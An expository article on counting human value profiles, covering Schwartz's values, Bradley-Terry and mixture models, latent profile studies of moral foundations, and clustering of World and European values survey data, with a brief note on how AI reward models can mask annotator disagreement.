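# How many distinct human value profiles exist, and whether preference data can reveal them

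## What a value profile is, and what counting them means

A value profile is a pattern of priorities across several values, such as care, loyalty, freedom and tradition. One person can have a profile, and a group can share one. Psychologists, sociologists and economists have tried to sort populations by value profile, using questionnaires, surveys and choice experiments. Computer scientists are now trying something similar with people's ratings of AI answers. The counts range from two profiles to eight or more, partly because studies ask different questions of different people, and partly because researchers are often counting different things when they say how many profiles exist.

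### Values, preferences and profiles

A value is a lasting view of what matters or is right that guides many separate choices. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, defines values as "desirable, trans-situational goals, varying in importance", which serve as guiding principles in people's lives. "Trans-situational" means that a value applies across situations, whereas an attitude or a norm usually concerns a specific action or object. A preference is narrower than a value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats it as a subjective comparison in which a particular agent prefers X to Y.

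Suppose Maria and Tom each have one free Saturday. An old friend has asked for help moving house, and a neighbour they hardly know has just come home from hospital and has nobody to cook or shop. Maria goes to the neighbour and Tom goes to the friend. Both believe in caring for people in need and standing by their friends, and both might mark the two values "very important" on a questionnaire. They differ in which one they put first when they can't act on both. Schwartz holds that people's values form an order of priority, and that this order characterises them as individuals. Schwartz (2022) adds that people rarely notice their values until an action brings two cherished ones into conflict, as Maria and Tom's choice does.

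Tom's choice on one Saturday shows a preference, but it is weak evidence of his value profile, because he may owe the friend a favour or dislike sickrooms. If he repeatedly sides with friends, relatives and colleagues over needier strangers, the loyalty-first profile becomes the better explanation. So to identify profiles, a researcher needs many choices from each person and needs to know which choices came from the same person.

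### From choices to scores

Even someone with settled priorities does not choose the same way every time. The Bradley-Terry model is a standard way to handle this. It gives each option a hidden score $s$ and makes the chance of choosing A over B depend only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

If helping the neighbour scores 2 for Maria and helping the friend scores 1, the difference is 1 and she picks the neighbour with probability 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73 percent. A difference of 2 gives 88 percent, and a difference of 0 gives an even chance. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability.

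AI developers use this model on a large scale. They show annotators two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They then train a reward model, usually a neural network, to score answers so that the score differences match the annotators' choices, and they use those scores to train the AI system itself. An ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score for all annotators, which can hide disagreement between them. For example, a score difference of 1 fits a group in which every annotator has a 73 percent chance of picking answer A, but it fits equally well a group in which 73 percent would always pick A and 27 percent would always pick B. If each person makes only one comparison, the two groups produce identical data, though only the second has lasting disagreement.

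### Three ways to count

"How many value profiles exist?" can mean how many distinct types of people there are, where each type shares a profile and few people fall between types. It can also mean how many groups a statistical model needs to predict people's answers as well as possible. Or it can mean how many categories a reader, a political campaign or a product team can use.

*What are the true clusters?* (Hennig, 2015) distinguishes "realist" aims, where the researcher wants to discover a structure that is really there, from "constructive" aims, where the researcher splits up the data for a practical purpose. Market segments can be useful whether or not customers fall into separate groups. Social class is harder to classify, because a society can have real inequality with no clear line between its classes, and the classes can still be a convenient way to describe it. A real category also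 may not show up in the data. In Hennig's example, men and women may not differ noticeably in their answers to an attitude survey, let alone form separate clusters.

Different criteria can give different counts within a single dataset. Schmidt, Seddig and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Profile Analysis of Human Values*, sorted 41,293 respondents to the European Social Survey by their scores on Schwartz's ten basic values, trying every number of groups from three to twenty. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a model for fitting the data and penalizes it for complexity, was still improving at twenty, so by that standard the data support more than twenty groups. The researchers settled on eight by considering whether the groups were distinct from one another, interpretable and related to people's other attitudes. Neither figure is a count of types, because the study compared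 eight groups with seven and with nine but, having started at three, never with no groups at all.

### The mixture model

Most counts of value profiles come from a mixture model, which treats each person as a member of one of $K$ hidden groups, or components, each with its own pattern of answers. For categorical answers researchers call the method latent class analysis, and for numerical scores latent profile analysis. In the categorical version, which van den Bergh, van Kollenburg and Vermunt (2018), in *Deciding on the Starting Number of Classes of a Latent Class Tree*, set out, the probability of person $i$'s whole set of answers $y_i$ to $J$ questions is a weighted sum over the components:

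$$P(y_i)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\prod_{j=1}^{J}P(y_{ij}\mid k)$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of the population in component $k$, and $P(y_{ij}\mid k)$ is the chance that a member of that component gives answer $y_{ij}$ to question $j$.

Suppose a population has two components and takes a survey with two questions, each a choice between a needy stranger and a friend. Sixty percent of people belong to a care-first component and choose the stranger with probability 0.8 on each question. The other 40 percent belong to a loyalty-first component and choose the stranger with probability 0.3 on each. The probability that a random person chooses the stranger both times is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.42.

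Multiplying the probabilities within each component assumes local independence. This means that among members of the same component, the answer to one question carries no information about the answer to another. Across the whole population, the answers are related. Of those who chose the stranger on the first question, 70 percent choose the stranger on the second, compared with 45 percent of the rest. In the model, this association comes entirely from mixing two groups. The assumption is risky because answers can be related for mundane reasons, such as two questions having nearly the same wording, and extra components can then appear only to account for the remaining association. Researchers sometimes relax the assumption for a particular pair of questions. In a survey of Americans' memberships that van den Bergh and colleagues reanalysed, the original eight-class model allowed belonging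 to a fraternity and belonging to a school fraternity to remain related within each class.

Membership in a component is also probabilistic. By Bayes's theorem, someone who chose the stranger twice belongs to the care-first component with probability 0.384/0.42, or 91 percent. For someone who chose the stranger once and the friend once, the probability is 53 percent. If an analyst assigns each person to the most likely component, these two people get the same label.

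In practice the analyst knows neither who belongs to which component nor how each component answers, but could work out either one from the other. The usual solution is a procedure called expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating the two. For example, the analyst might have a list of adults' heights without their sexes. The analyst starts with a guess, say two equally large groups, one averaging 1.74 metres with a standard deviation of 8 centimetres and the other averaging 1.58 metres with a standard deviation of 7 centimetres. In the expectation step, the analyst uses this guess to compute each person's probability of belonging to each group. Somebody 1.70 metres tall belongs to the taller group with probability 0.77. In the maximization step, the analyst recalculates the average and spread of each group, counting that person 77 percent towards the taller group and 23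 percent towards the shorter. The analyst repeats both steps until the figures stop changing.

The procedure can settle on a poor solution if the starting guess is unlucky, so Schmidt and colleagues ran their maximum-likelihood analysis from 500 to 2,000 random starting points for each number of groups. A more basic limit is that the analyst chooses $K$ beforehand. If $K$ is set to two, the procedure will return two unlabeled groups even from a list of only women's heights.

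In the 1990 European Values Survey, 21,468 respondents picked their first and second priorities from sets of four national aims. Van den Bergh and colleagues fitted a mixture model to these choices. Each class in the model has its own score for every aim, and the difference between two scores determines the probability of choosing one aim over the other, as in the Bradley-Terry model. In the class that earlier researchers had labelled postmaterialist, giving people more say at work scores 1.66 and economic growth scores 0.30, so a member offered only those two aims would choose more say at work about 80 percent of the time. In the class labelled conservative, the scores are 0.01 and 1.59, and a member would choose more say at work 17 percent of the time.

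Those are large differences in priorities, but the number of classes is still unclear. The BIC was still falling at ten classes, and the original researchers chose four because they could interpret them. Van den Bergh and colleagues started from those four and split each class further wherever that lowered the BIC, which gave seven. They do not present the seven as the true classes, and write that exploratory work usually aims for a description that fits reasonably well and is easy to interpret.

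### Dimensions instead of groups

A factor model explains the same kind of data without groups. It places each person somewhere on one or more dimensions, and answers shift gradually with position. In the simplest case person $i$'s score on question $j$ is

$$y_{ij}=\mu_j+\lambda_j\theta_i+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the person's position, $\mu_j$ is the average answer, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the question reflects the dimension, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is chance. Local independence usually holds here as well, since people at the same position have unrelated answers apart from it. The disagreement between the two models is over what lies behind the association: membership of a group, or a place on a scale.

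Schwartz's own theory leans towards scales. He arranges the ten values around a circle, which he describes as a motivational continuum, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Two dimensions summarise the circle. One runs from self-enhancement (power, achievement) to concern for others (universalism, benevolence), and the other from conservation to openness to change. If people are spread evenly across these dimensions, there are as many profiles as people, and any smaller number depends on where someone chooses to draw the lines.

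The data may not settle which account is right. In the two-question survey above, the mixture model gives 42 percent choosing the stranger twice, 22 percent choosing the friend twice, and 18 percent for each of the two mixed patterns. A model without the two components gives exactly the same percentages if each person's chance of choosing the stranger varies smoothly across the population, in a single hump with an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.24. Two questions therefore cannot distinguish the two models, however many people answer them. Longer questionnaires rule out more possibilities, though how many more is a separate mathematical question.

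A good fit from a mixture model is thus weak evidence for types, because the model assumes them from the start. *Representing subpopulations with latent profile analysis*, an introduction to the method that uses exercisers' goals as its example, states that finite mixture models assume two or more distinct subgroups. Hybrids called factor mixture models sort people into classes and also let members of a class differ by degree, but the difficulty remains. *Exploring Sensory Subgroups in Typical Development and Autism Spectrum Development*, which applies such a hybrid to sensory processing, cites an argument by Fushing and McAssey that asking for the "optimal" number of classes may be ill-posed unless the subgroups are well separated and do not overlap.

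### Cutting a bell curve into three

Suppose the tendency to put care before loyalty follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Most people are near the middle, and the numbers fall smoothly on both sides, with no gaps that would divide people into types. A researcher could still cut the curve at −0.43 and +0.43 to make three groups of equal size, and call them loyalists, balancers and carers.

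The groups look convincing because their average positions differ (−1.09, 0 and +1.09) and they predict behaviour. If a person's position is used as the score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula, someone at 0 helps the needy stranger half the time and someone at 1 does so 73 percent of the time. The loyalists then help the stranger in about 26 percent of cases, the balancers in 50 percent and the carers in 74 percent. In a survey of a few thousand people, these differences would be highly significant, and they would appear again in a survey the following year.

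The labels are less informative near the cuts. A carer who only just clears the upper cut helps the stranger 61 percent of the time, which is closer to the balancers' average than to the carers'. Someone just below the cut behaves almost identically but has a different label. The choice of three groups isn't special either. Knowing which third someone belongs to captures 79 percent of the variation in the underlying scale, knowing which fifth captures 90 percent, and finer cuts always capture more. Different averages and successful prediction can't distinguish real types from a smooth scale, because both would produce them.

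This population therefore has no types separated by gaps, though three categories may be an excellent summary of it. The number of components that predicts best depends on the shape the analyst assumes for a component. If the shape is a bell curve and the population follows one exactly, a single component is enough. Real scores never follow one exactly, and Hennig points out that a distribution only slightly different from a given mixture can be matched as closely as one likes by a mixture with more, and potentially quite different, components.

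Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, proved that this worry applies to Bayesian analyses, which assign a probability to each possible number of components. Under mild conditions, if the assumed component shape is even slightly wrong, the probability of any particular number goes to zero as the data grow. This happens because a larger sample exposes smaller departures from the assumed shape, and the model adds components to fit them. The estimate can therefore look stable at any given sample size and still rise when more people join the survey. Setting a maximum number does not help much, because with enough data the estimate will typically equal that maximum.

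## Moral questionnaires: profiles built on the moral foundations

Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph set out in 2004, holds that people everywhere share a small set of moral intuitions, and that cultures and individuals build on some more than others. The original five foundations are care (protecting others from harm), fairness (reciprocity and just treatment), loyalty (standing by one's group), authority (respect for legitimate leaders and traditions), and sanctity or purity (avoiding whatever seems to degrade the body or spirit). Psychologists call care and fairness the individualizing foundations because they protect individuals, and the other three the binding foundations because they hold groups together.

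The Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) has 30 items, six for each foundation. Respondents use a six-point scale to rate how relevant 15 considerations are to judging right and wrong, such as whether someone cared for a weak person, and how much they agree with 15 statements, such as that all children need to learn respect for authority. Their six answers for each foundation make up one score.

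Atari, Haidt and colleagues developed a second version, the MFQ-2, in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023). They split fairness into equality (equal treatment and equal outcomes) and proportionality (rewards that match merit or contribution), which makes six scales. A person can want rewards to follow merit and also want less inequality, so equality and proportionality are not opposite ends of one scale. The team started from 116 candidate statements and aimed for a final 36. Respondents now rate only how well each statement describes them.

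### Five foundations are five dimensions

The five or six foundations are dimensions, so every respondent gets a score on each one, and the theory doesn't sort people into types such as care people and loyalty people. It also doesn't require exactly five foundations. According to Atari and colleagues, its founders have held only that morality is more than one thing, and have looked for the candidate foundations with the best evidence.

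If a researcher marks each person as high or low on each of five scales, there are 32 possible patterns, and six scales allow 64. Most of these patterns are uncommon because some scores rise and fall together. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) describes a sample of 1,282 Norwegians in which care and fairness, the individualizing foundations, correlate at 0.61, and the three binding foundations correlate with one another at 0.64 to 0.67. Correlations between the two sets are only 0.08 to 0.37. Two scores, one for individualizing and one for binding, therefore capture much of the information in the five scores. Marking people as high or low on each of the two gives four patterns.

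### How studies have grouped people

Early research compared political groups. Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009), in *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations*, found that liberals endorsed care and fairness more than the other three foundations, while conservatives endorsed all five more equally. The researchers compared the averages of two groups they had chosen beforehand, so their comparison could not show how many profiles exist.

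In the same year, Haidt, Graham and Joseph's *Above and Below Left–Right* used cluster analysis to group people with similar scores, without using their politics, and described four clusters. Secular liberals scored high on care and fairness and low on the binding foundations, libertarians scored low on all five foundations, the religious left scored fairly high on all five, and social conservatives scored high on the binding foundations and lower on care and fairness. Two dimensions, one for care and fairness and one for the binding foundations, would give the same four patterns.

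Later researchers mostly used latent profile analysis, the mixture model for numerical scores. In *Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation Predict Different Moral Signatures*, Milojev, Osborne and colleagues (2014) expected the five foundations to combine into four to six patterns. They found four profiles in a national sample of 3,635 New Zealanders. High moralists scored high on all five foundations, moderates in the middle and neutrals low, while individuators scored high on care and fairness but lower on the binding foundations. Greenway, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond the Liberal–Conservative Binary*, found the same four profiles among 313 American churchgoers.

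Skalski-Bednarz, Toussaint and colleagues (2025) surveyed 927 Canadians for *Latent Profile Analysis of Moral Foundations* and settled on three profiles, the same ones without the moderates. A conference poster by Parnes, Lord and colleagues (2017), *A Latent Profile Analysis of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire*, also gave three. According to Dolan (2025), in *Researchers uncover different hierarchies of moral concern among liberals and conservatives*, Pedro Costa and Paulo Moreira found three as well when they used cluster analysis on 425 Portuguese adults in *Unveiling the Moral Priorities of Liberals and Conservatives*. Individuators made up about 38 percent of that sample, high moralists 26 percent and "low moralists" 20 percent, but Dolan does not account for the remaining 16 percent.

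Two studies used less familiar labels for their profiles. *The Extreme Moral Diversity of Men Convicted of Violence Against Their Partners* (Vecina and Chacón, 2021) found four profiles among 376 men in court-mandated treatment. *Latent profile analysis of ethical consumers in the United States and Malaysia* (Shim and Cho, 2022) surveyed more than 1,000 people and found three profiles common to both countries and one unique to each.

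| Study | Sample | Method | K | Profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haidt, Graham and Joseph | Visitors to a research website | Cluster analysis | 4 | Secular liberals, libertarians, religious left, social conservatives |
| Milojev and colleagues | 3,635 New Zealanders | Latent profile analysis | 4 | High moralists, individuators, moderates, neutrals |
| Greenway and colleagues | 313 US churchgoers | Latent profile analysis | 4 | High moralists, individuators, moderates, neutrals |
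| Vecina and Chacón | 376 men convicted of partner violence | Latent profile analysis | 4 | Sacralizers, purists, all for one, moral outsiders |
| Shim and Cho | Over 1,000 people in the US and Malaysia | Latent profile analysis | 4 in each country | Enthusiasts, interested, indifferent; progressivists (US only), intuitionists (Malaysia only) |
| Skalski-Bednarz and colleagues | 927 Canadians | Latent profile analysis | 3 | High moralists, individuators, neutrals |
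| Costa and Moreira | 425 Portuguese adults | Cluster analysis | 3 | High moralists, individuators, low moralists |

Individuators and people who score high or low on every foundation appear in studies from New Zealand, the United States, Canada and Portugal. No group in those four studies puts loyalty and authority clearly above care. Average scores may explain why. Norwegians, for example, average 5 to 7 points lower on each binding foundation than on care and fairness, on a scale from 6 to 36, so someone unusually devoted to the binding foundations may score only about as high on them as on care and fairness.

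The shares are harder to compare than the labels. The Portuguese sample averaged about 31 years old, and 301 of its 425 members were women, while the Canadian sample averaged 45 and was about half women. Zakharin and Bates (2026), in *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations*, estimated that an 80-year-old scores 0.78 standard deviations higher on the binding foundations than an 18-year-old. An older sample will therefore contain more high moralists even if the profiles are the same. But age and gender are poor guides to an individual's profile. *That is Unacceptable* (2025), a study of people's judgments about online "cancelling", found no significant relationship between its annotators' foundation scores and their age or gender, so it grouped them by their questionnaire answers.

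### Checking the Canadian count

Skalski-Bednarz and colleagues fitted models with one to four profiles and chose three. The BICs were 10,589, 9,715, 9,270 and 9,454 respectively, so the three-profile model had the lowest, and therefore best, score. They conjectured that Canadians may hold more polarised attitudes than New Zealanders or Americans and so lack a moderate group.

Another explanation is an error in the table. The researchers also reported a sample-size-adjusted BIC, which differs from the ordinary one only in having a smaller penalty for each parameter. In a sample of 927 the difference is 3.18 points per parameter, so dividing the gap between the two figures by 3.18 gives the number of parameters in a model. The gaps for one to four profiles are 32, 51, 89 and 70 points, which correspond to 10, 16, 28 and 22 parameters. A standard model for five scales and $K$ profiles has five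 averages per profile, five variances that all profiles share, and $K-1$ group shares. That is $6K+4$ parameters in all, or 10, 16, 22 and 28 for one to four profiles. The fit figures for three and four profiles therefore seem to have been swapped. If so, the BIC falls with each added profile and favours four, the same number as in New Zealand and the United States, and the Canadian result needs no separate explanation.

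The comparison with one profile is also weak, for a different reason. The one-profile model's ten parameters are five averages and five variances, so it treats the five scales as uncorrelated across the whole population. But authority and sanctity correlate at 0.67 in this sample, so any model that can produce correlations will beat the one-profile model, whether or not the population contains types.

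A fairer rival is a single group whose scores follow bell curves and correlate as the Canadians' scores do. Its BIC follows from the published correlations. If $R$ is the table of correlations and $N$ the number of people, adding the ten correlations changes the BIC by

$$N\ln\det R+10\ln N = 927\times(-1.806)+68\approx-1{,}606$$

This lowers the BIC from 10,589 to about 8,980, a better fit than any profile solution in the study. A single continuous distribution of people therefore describes these scores better than three or four groups within which the scores are uncorrelated. Groups within which the scores can correlate might fit better still, so the calculation does not rule out types, but the study's fit figures provide no evidence for them.

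The neutrals' much lower published average on care cannot count as evidence of a separate type, because the profile averages are inconsistent with the standard deviation reported for the whole sample. Neutrals average 2.99, compared with 5.40 for high moralists and 5.24 for individuators. Groups of those sizes with those averages would by themselves give the sample a standard deviation of 1.04, but the paper reports 0.58. The mistake is probably in the profile averages, since the BIC of the one-profile model closely matches the reported standard deviations.

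### High on everything

Skalski-Bednarz and colleagues describe their high moralists and neutrals as having a similar pattern at different intensities. In New Zealand, three of the four profiles were high, middle and low versions of roughly the same pattern. The United States and Malaysia shared three profiles (moral enthusiasts, the morally interested and the morally indifferent), which also sound like three levels of one quantity. The remaining profile leaned towards liberal ethics in the United States and was relativistic in Malaysia.

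A response style would also affect level. Some people favour the top of any rating scale, and others stay near the middle or rate everything low. If a questionnaire treats every "agree" as support for a foundation, the first group will look like high moralists and the second like moderates or neutrals, whatever their values.

A common correction is to ipsatize the scores, which means subtracting each person's own average from each of their scores:

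$$x^{*}_{ij}=x_{ij}-\frac{1}{J}\sum_{k=1}^{J}x_{ik}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is person $i$'s score on scale $j$, and $J$ is the number of scales. Suppose Anna scores 6 on care and fairness and 5 on each binding foundation, and Ben scores 4 and 3 on the same scales. Their raw scores make Anna look like a high moralist and Ben like a neutral. Subtracting their averages, 5.4 for Anna and 3.4 for Ben, leaves both with +0.6 on care and fairness and −0.4 on the rest. Clara, who scores 6 on care and fairness and 2 on the rest, ends up with +2.4 and −1.6. The correction removes the difference between Anna and Ben but still distinguishes them from Clara.

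Costa and Moreira ipsatized scores in Portugal, so that each person's scores added up to zero. On these corrected scores, liberals put care and fairness first, and conservatives gave priority to loyalty, authority and purity. Dolan calls this a clearer picture than the raw scores gave. However, Costa and Moreira's three clusters must come from scores that still contained each person's overall level, because nobody can be high or low on all five foundations after ipsatizing.

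That constraint also makes the scores correlated. If five scores must add up to zero and vary equally, their correlations average −0.25. The usual mixture model assumes local independence, meaning that scores are unrelated within each profile, so it may add profiles just to account for correlations that the subtraction created. Researchers who ipsatize need a model that allows for these correlations, and they may find a different number of profiles than they would in the raw scores.

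The more basic objection to ipsatizing is that differences in people's overall scores may be real. Anna may care more than Ben about right and wrong, and the subtraction would then discard that moral difference along with the response style. *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* (Wild, Fobi and Möhring, 2025) mentions both a general morality factor and a response bias as possible influences on the questionnaire's results. The questionnaire alone can't separate them, because both raise every score.

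Evidence from outside the questionnaire is mixed. High moralists in Canada reported more emotional forgiveness than neutrals (3.98 against 3.31 on a five-point scale), but they did so by rating statements again, so a habit of choosing high numbers could raise both results. High moralists in Portugal reported more religious belief and behaviour. Such a habit is harder to use as an explanation for how often someone attends services, but attendance may reflect their sanctity and authority scores specifically rather than general moral seriousness.

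The American churchgoers provide a better test, because Greenway and colleagues let them give part of their payment to charity. High moralists described themselves as more generous towards other people than moderates did. The profiles did not differ in total donations or in donations to the churchgoers' own religious group or to secular groups, but Individuators gave more than the others to a charity run by Muslims. In this sample, the pattern of people's moral foundation scores predicted a donation choice, while the overall level of their scores was related to how generous they said they were. With only 313 people in four groups, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in total giving.

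Vecina and Chacón found a more direct link to self-presentation. Two of their four groups, the "sacralizers" and the "purists", tended to exaggerate moral concerns, and these men also scored highest on self-deception and thought best of their own morality. The four profiles were stable from before treatment to after it, so a passing mood is unlikely to explain them, but a lasting habit of self-flattery could.

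Excluding suspicious respondents is only a partial remedy. Musa, Müller and Hopp (2026), in *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany*, plan to drop anyone whose 36 answers have a standard deviation below 0.50. This would exclude people who click the same answer throughout, but also sincere respondents who care about everything equally. It would keep someone like Anna, whose answers are high but vary a little. Raw scores are defensible for measuring how strongly people hold moral views, and ipsatized scores for measuring which concerns they put first. A value profile, as a pattern of priorities, is closer to what ipsatized scores measure. On that reading, high moralists, moderates and neutrals may be one profile at three levels.

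### Whether countries are comparable

To compare profiles between countries, the questions must work the same way in each. Psychologists first test whether the same questions group together in every country, then whether each question reflects its dimension equally strongly (the $\lambda_j$ of the factor model), and then whether the question averages $\mu_j$ match. Because profiles are defined by average scores, comparing them requires all three conditions to hold. If a translated purity statement sounds milder than the original, people with the same values will score higher in that language and may be assigned to another profile.

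The original questionnaire has a poor record on these tests. In a study of 27 countries, the five-factor model did not converge, according to a review of personality measures, *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* (2026). Atari and colleagues summarise a comparison of Iran and the United States in which the questionnaire failed all three tests. Translators had trouble with a statement that some acts are wrong because they are "unnatural". Doğruyol and colleagues found the same five factors in Western and non-Western societies, but Atari and colleagues object that dividing the world in two is too crude.

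In the American data, care and fairness formed one network and loyalty, authority and purity formed another, with no connection between them, whereas in the Iranian data all five concerns were densely connected. An individuator scores high on the first set and low on the second. Where people who score high on one concern tend to score high on all of them, few will fit that description, and most of the variation will be in how strongly people endorse all five. The profiles found only in the United States or only in Malaysia may therefore reflect different values, but they could also come from differences in how the questions work.

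The MFQ-2 does better. Atari and colleagues tested it on 3,902 people in 19 populations and found good reliability and validity. In *Proportionality as a predictor of utilitarian sacrifices*, Cantarero, Wnęk and colleagues (2026) found an acceptable fit for its six scales in Poland. Among 1,049 trainee teachers in Ghana, Wild and colleagues found support for the six scales but only weak support for the division into individualizing and binding. This division separates individuators from everyone else, so the profile may not hold even in populations where the six scales do.

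### What the scales can tell apart

The structure of the original questionnaire is also disputed within Western countries. *Remapping the foundations of morality* (Zakharin and Bates, 2021) reported five studies with 11,496 people in total and found that no previously proposed model fitted adequately. A British study suggested that two factors, compassion and traditionalism, were enough. Later work with the MFQ-2 suggests more factors, because loyalty to one's own group and to one's country may be separate.

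If two factors are enough, the five scores are repeated, noisy measurements of the same two dimensions, and the profiles are regions in a two-dimensional space. If loyalty has two parts, someone who would do anything for friends but feels nothing for the nation gets the same middling score on a single loyalty scale as someone with the opposite loyalties. Merging or splitting scales can therefore change $K$ even when the people stay the same.

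Measurement error limits the profiles further. Cronbach's alpha, a common estimate of reliability, is near 1 when the answers that make up a scale agree closely and near 0 when they have little in common. Musa and colleagues cite alphas for the original questionnaire from 0.24 for loyalty to 0.69 for fairness. The Canadian figures were much better, from 0.78 to 0.91. But a profile depends on differences between a person's scores, and differences are less reliable than the scores themselves. For two scales with similar spread, average reliability $\bar\rho$ and correlation $r$, the reliability of the difference is

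$$\rho_D=\frac{\bar\rho-r}{1-r}$$

In the Canadian data, care and fairness have an average alpha of 0.79 and a correlation of 0.58, so the difference between the two scores has a reliability of 0.50. Half of the variation in how people rank care against fairness is therefore noise. Care and authority correlate at only 0.16, and the reliability of their difference is about 0.79. The questionnaire can measure a person's overall level and how far they favour the individualizing foundations over the binding ones, but it is much worse at measuring finer priorities. This may be why studies keep finding the same few profiles. A group that cares deeply about suffering but little about fairness would be hard to find even if it existed.

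None of the grouping studies in the table used the MFQ-2, whose better scales might reveal more groups. For instance, splitting fairness could separate individuators who want equal outcomes from those who want rewards for merit. The new scales also create a new risk of overcounting, because a mixture model built from bell curves may add components merely to fit lopsided scores. In the American sample that Zakharin and Bates analysed in 2026, care averaged 4.05 out of 5 with a standard deviation of 0.83, and many people scored near the maximum. A bell curve with those figures would put about 13 percent of people above the highest possible score. Purity scores are lopsided in the other direction, bunched near the minimum.

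## Cross-national surveys: clusters in the World Values Survey and the European Social Survey

The World Values Survey (WVS) began in 1981 and has since covered religion, family, work, politics and trust in more than 100 countries, in waves several years apart. Researchers often pool its data with those of the European Values Survey, which shares many of its questions. The European Social Survey (ESS) is conducted every two years among people aged 15 and over in around 30 countries, and includes a short measure of Schwartz's ten values. Both projects aim for nationally representative samples and interview new people each time, so researchers can use them to track changes in a population but not in an individual.

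These surveys reach tens of thousands of people at once, whereas most of the moral foundations studies reached a few hundred. Even with the larger samples, researchers have not agreed on the number of profiles. They have used the two surveys to sort people into anywhere from two to seven groups, and Schmidt and colleagues settled on eight.

### Schwartz's ten values

Schwartz arranges ten values in a circle: universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature), benevolence (the welfare of people close to oneself), tradition, conformity, security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction, which is next to universalism. Neighbouring values are compatible because they share a motive. Universalism and benevolence, for example, both involve concern for more than one's own interests. The ten values form four larger groups: self-transcendence (concern for others), conservation,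 self-enhancement and openness to change.

The theory makes a prediction about individuals as well. Someone who puts one value first should rate its neighbours nearly as high and the values opposite it lowest. In an idealised version, person $i$'s score on value $j$ is

$$x_{ij}=m_i+a_i\cos(\varphi_j-\theta_i)$$

where $\varphi_j$ is the position of the value on the circle, $\theta_i$ is the direction of the person's priorities, $a_i$ is how strong those priorities are, and $m_i$ is the person's average rating. Suppose the ten values are equally spaced and Ines has an average of 4, a strength of 1 and a direction that points at universalism. She scores 5 on universalism, 4.8 on benevolence and self-direction, and 3 on power.

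*Archetypical value profiles in values research*, a conference paper on the ESS, argues from this structure that the number of value profiles must be limited. The circle does rule out many combinations, such as loving both tradition and adventure while caring little for anything else. But it doesn't fix the number of profiles, since the direction $\theta_i$ could in principle be any angle. Even the number of values is partly a choice. Rudnev, Magun and Schmidt (2014) point out in *The Stability of the Value Typology of Europeans* that Schwartz first distinguished eleven, and if values form a continuum, a questionnaire's designer can divide it into as many as they like.

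The ESS version has 21 short portraits of people, such as someone who wants to be rich or someone who thinks everyone should be treated equally. Respondents rate each portrait on a six-point scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". Researchers can average the answers into ten scores, reduce them to two dimensions by subtracting conservation from openness and self-enhancement from self-transcendence, or analyse the 21 answers directly.

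### Countries and the people in them

The best-known picture of the WVS is a map of countries by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. One axis runs from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression, with boundaries drawn around cultural zones such as Protestant Europe. Magun and Rudnev (2010) observe in *Between-country and Within-country Variation of Basic Human Values in Europe* that each point on such a map represents a country's average resident. Grouping the points can therefore show how many kinds of national average exist, but not how many kinds of people. If half a country were devout traditionalists and the other half secular individualists, its point would fall in the middle, even though no resident held values in between.

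Inglehart and Welzel defended the use of national averages in 2010 by arguing that differences between countries "dwarf" those within them. They drew an ellipse the size of the average standard deviation within a country, which took up a tiny part of the map. But if the ellipse extends one standard deviation in each direction and scores follow bell curves, it covers only 39 percent of a typical country's population. In *Within and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe*, a 2012 working paper, Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt reply that the claim does not hold for Europe on Schwartz's two dimensions. European national averages on those dimensions are much closer together than two within-country standard deviations, so the populations overlap heavily.

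*Schwartz values in Europe* (Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt, 2014) sorts Europeans into five value classes and estimates each class's share in 29 countries. A rough estimate from these shares, counting every country equally, is that about 7 percent of the variation in class membership lies between countries and 93 percent within them. The class that varies most between countries puts openness and concern for others first. Its estimated share is 52 percent in Switzerland and rounds to zero in Turkey, Romania, Russia and Slovakia. Even for this class, only 17 percent of the variation is between countries, compared with 4 to 5 percent for each of the other four.

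Answers to a broader questionnaire can nevertheless reveal which country people live in. *Endogenous Partitions* (2023), by the economists Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg, pooled WVS respondents from China, Zimbabwe and the United States and used an algorithm to divide them into three groups based only on their answers. One group contained 96.5 percent of the Chinese respondents, another 98.2 percent of the Zimbabweans and the third 79.5 percent of the Americans.

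These results are compatible because small differences add up. Suppose two countries' averages differ by half a standard deviation on each of 50 unrelated questions. On any single question, 94 percent of the variation lies within the countries, and a guess at someone's country based on their answer would be right only 60 percent of the time. A guess based on all 50 answers would be right 96 percent of the time. So a cluster analysis of people from very different countries may mostly group them by country, even if compatriots disagree about almost everything on the questionnaire.

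### Seven subcultures across 57 countries

Blaydes and Grimmer (2020), in *Political cultures*, combined the two levels in one model of WVS data from 57 countries. They assumed that the same subcultures exist all over the world and that countries differ in how many people belong to each. For a person in country $c$, the probability of a set of answers $y_i$ is

$$P(y_i\mid c)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_{ck}\,P(y_i\mid k)$$

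This is the mixture model, except that the share $\pi_{ck}$ of subculture $k$ varies by country $c$. The subculture's typical answers are the same everywhere, so a secular liberal in Brazil and one in Japan can belong to the same subculture, even if it is common in one country and rare in the other.

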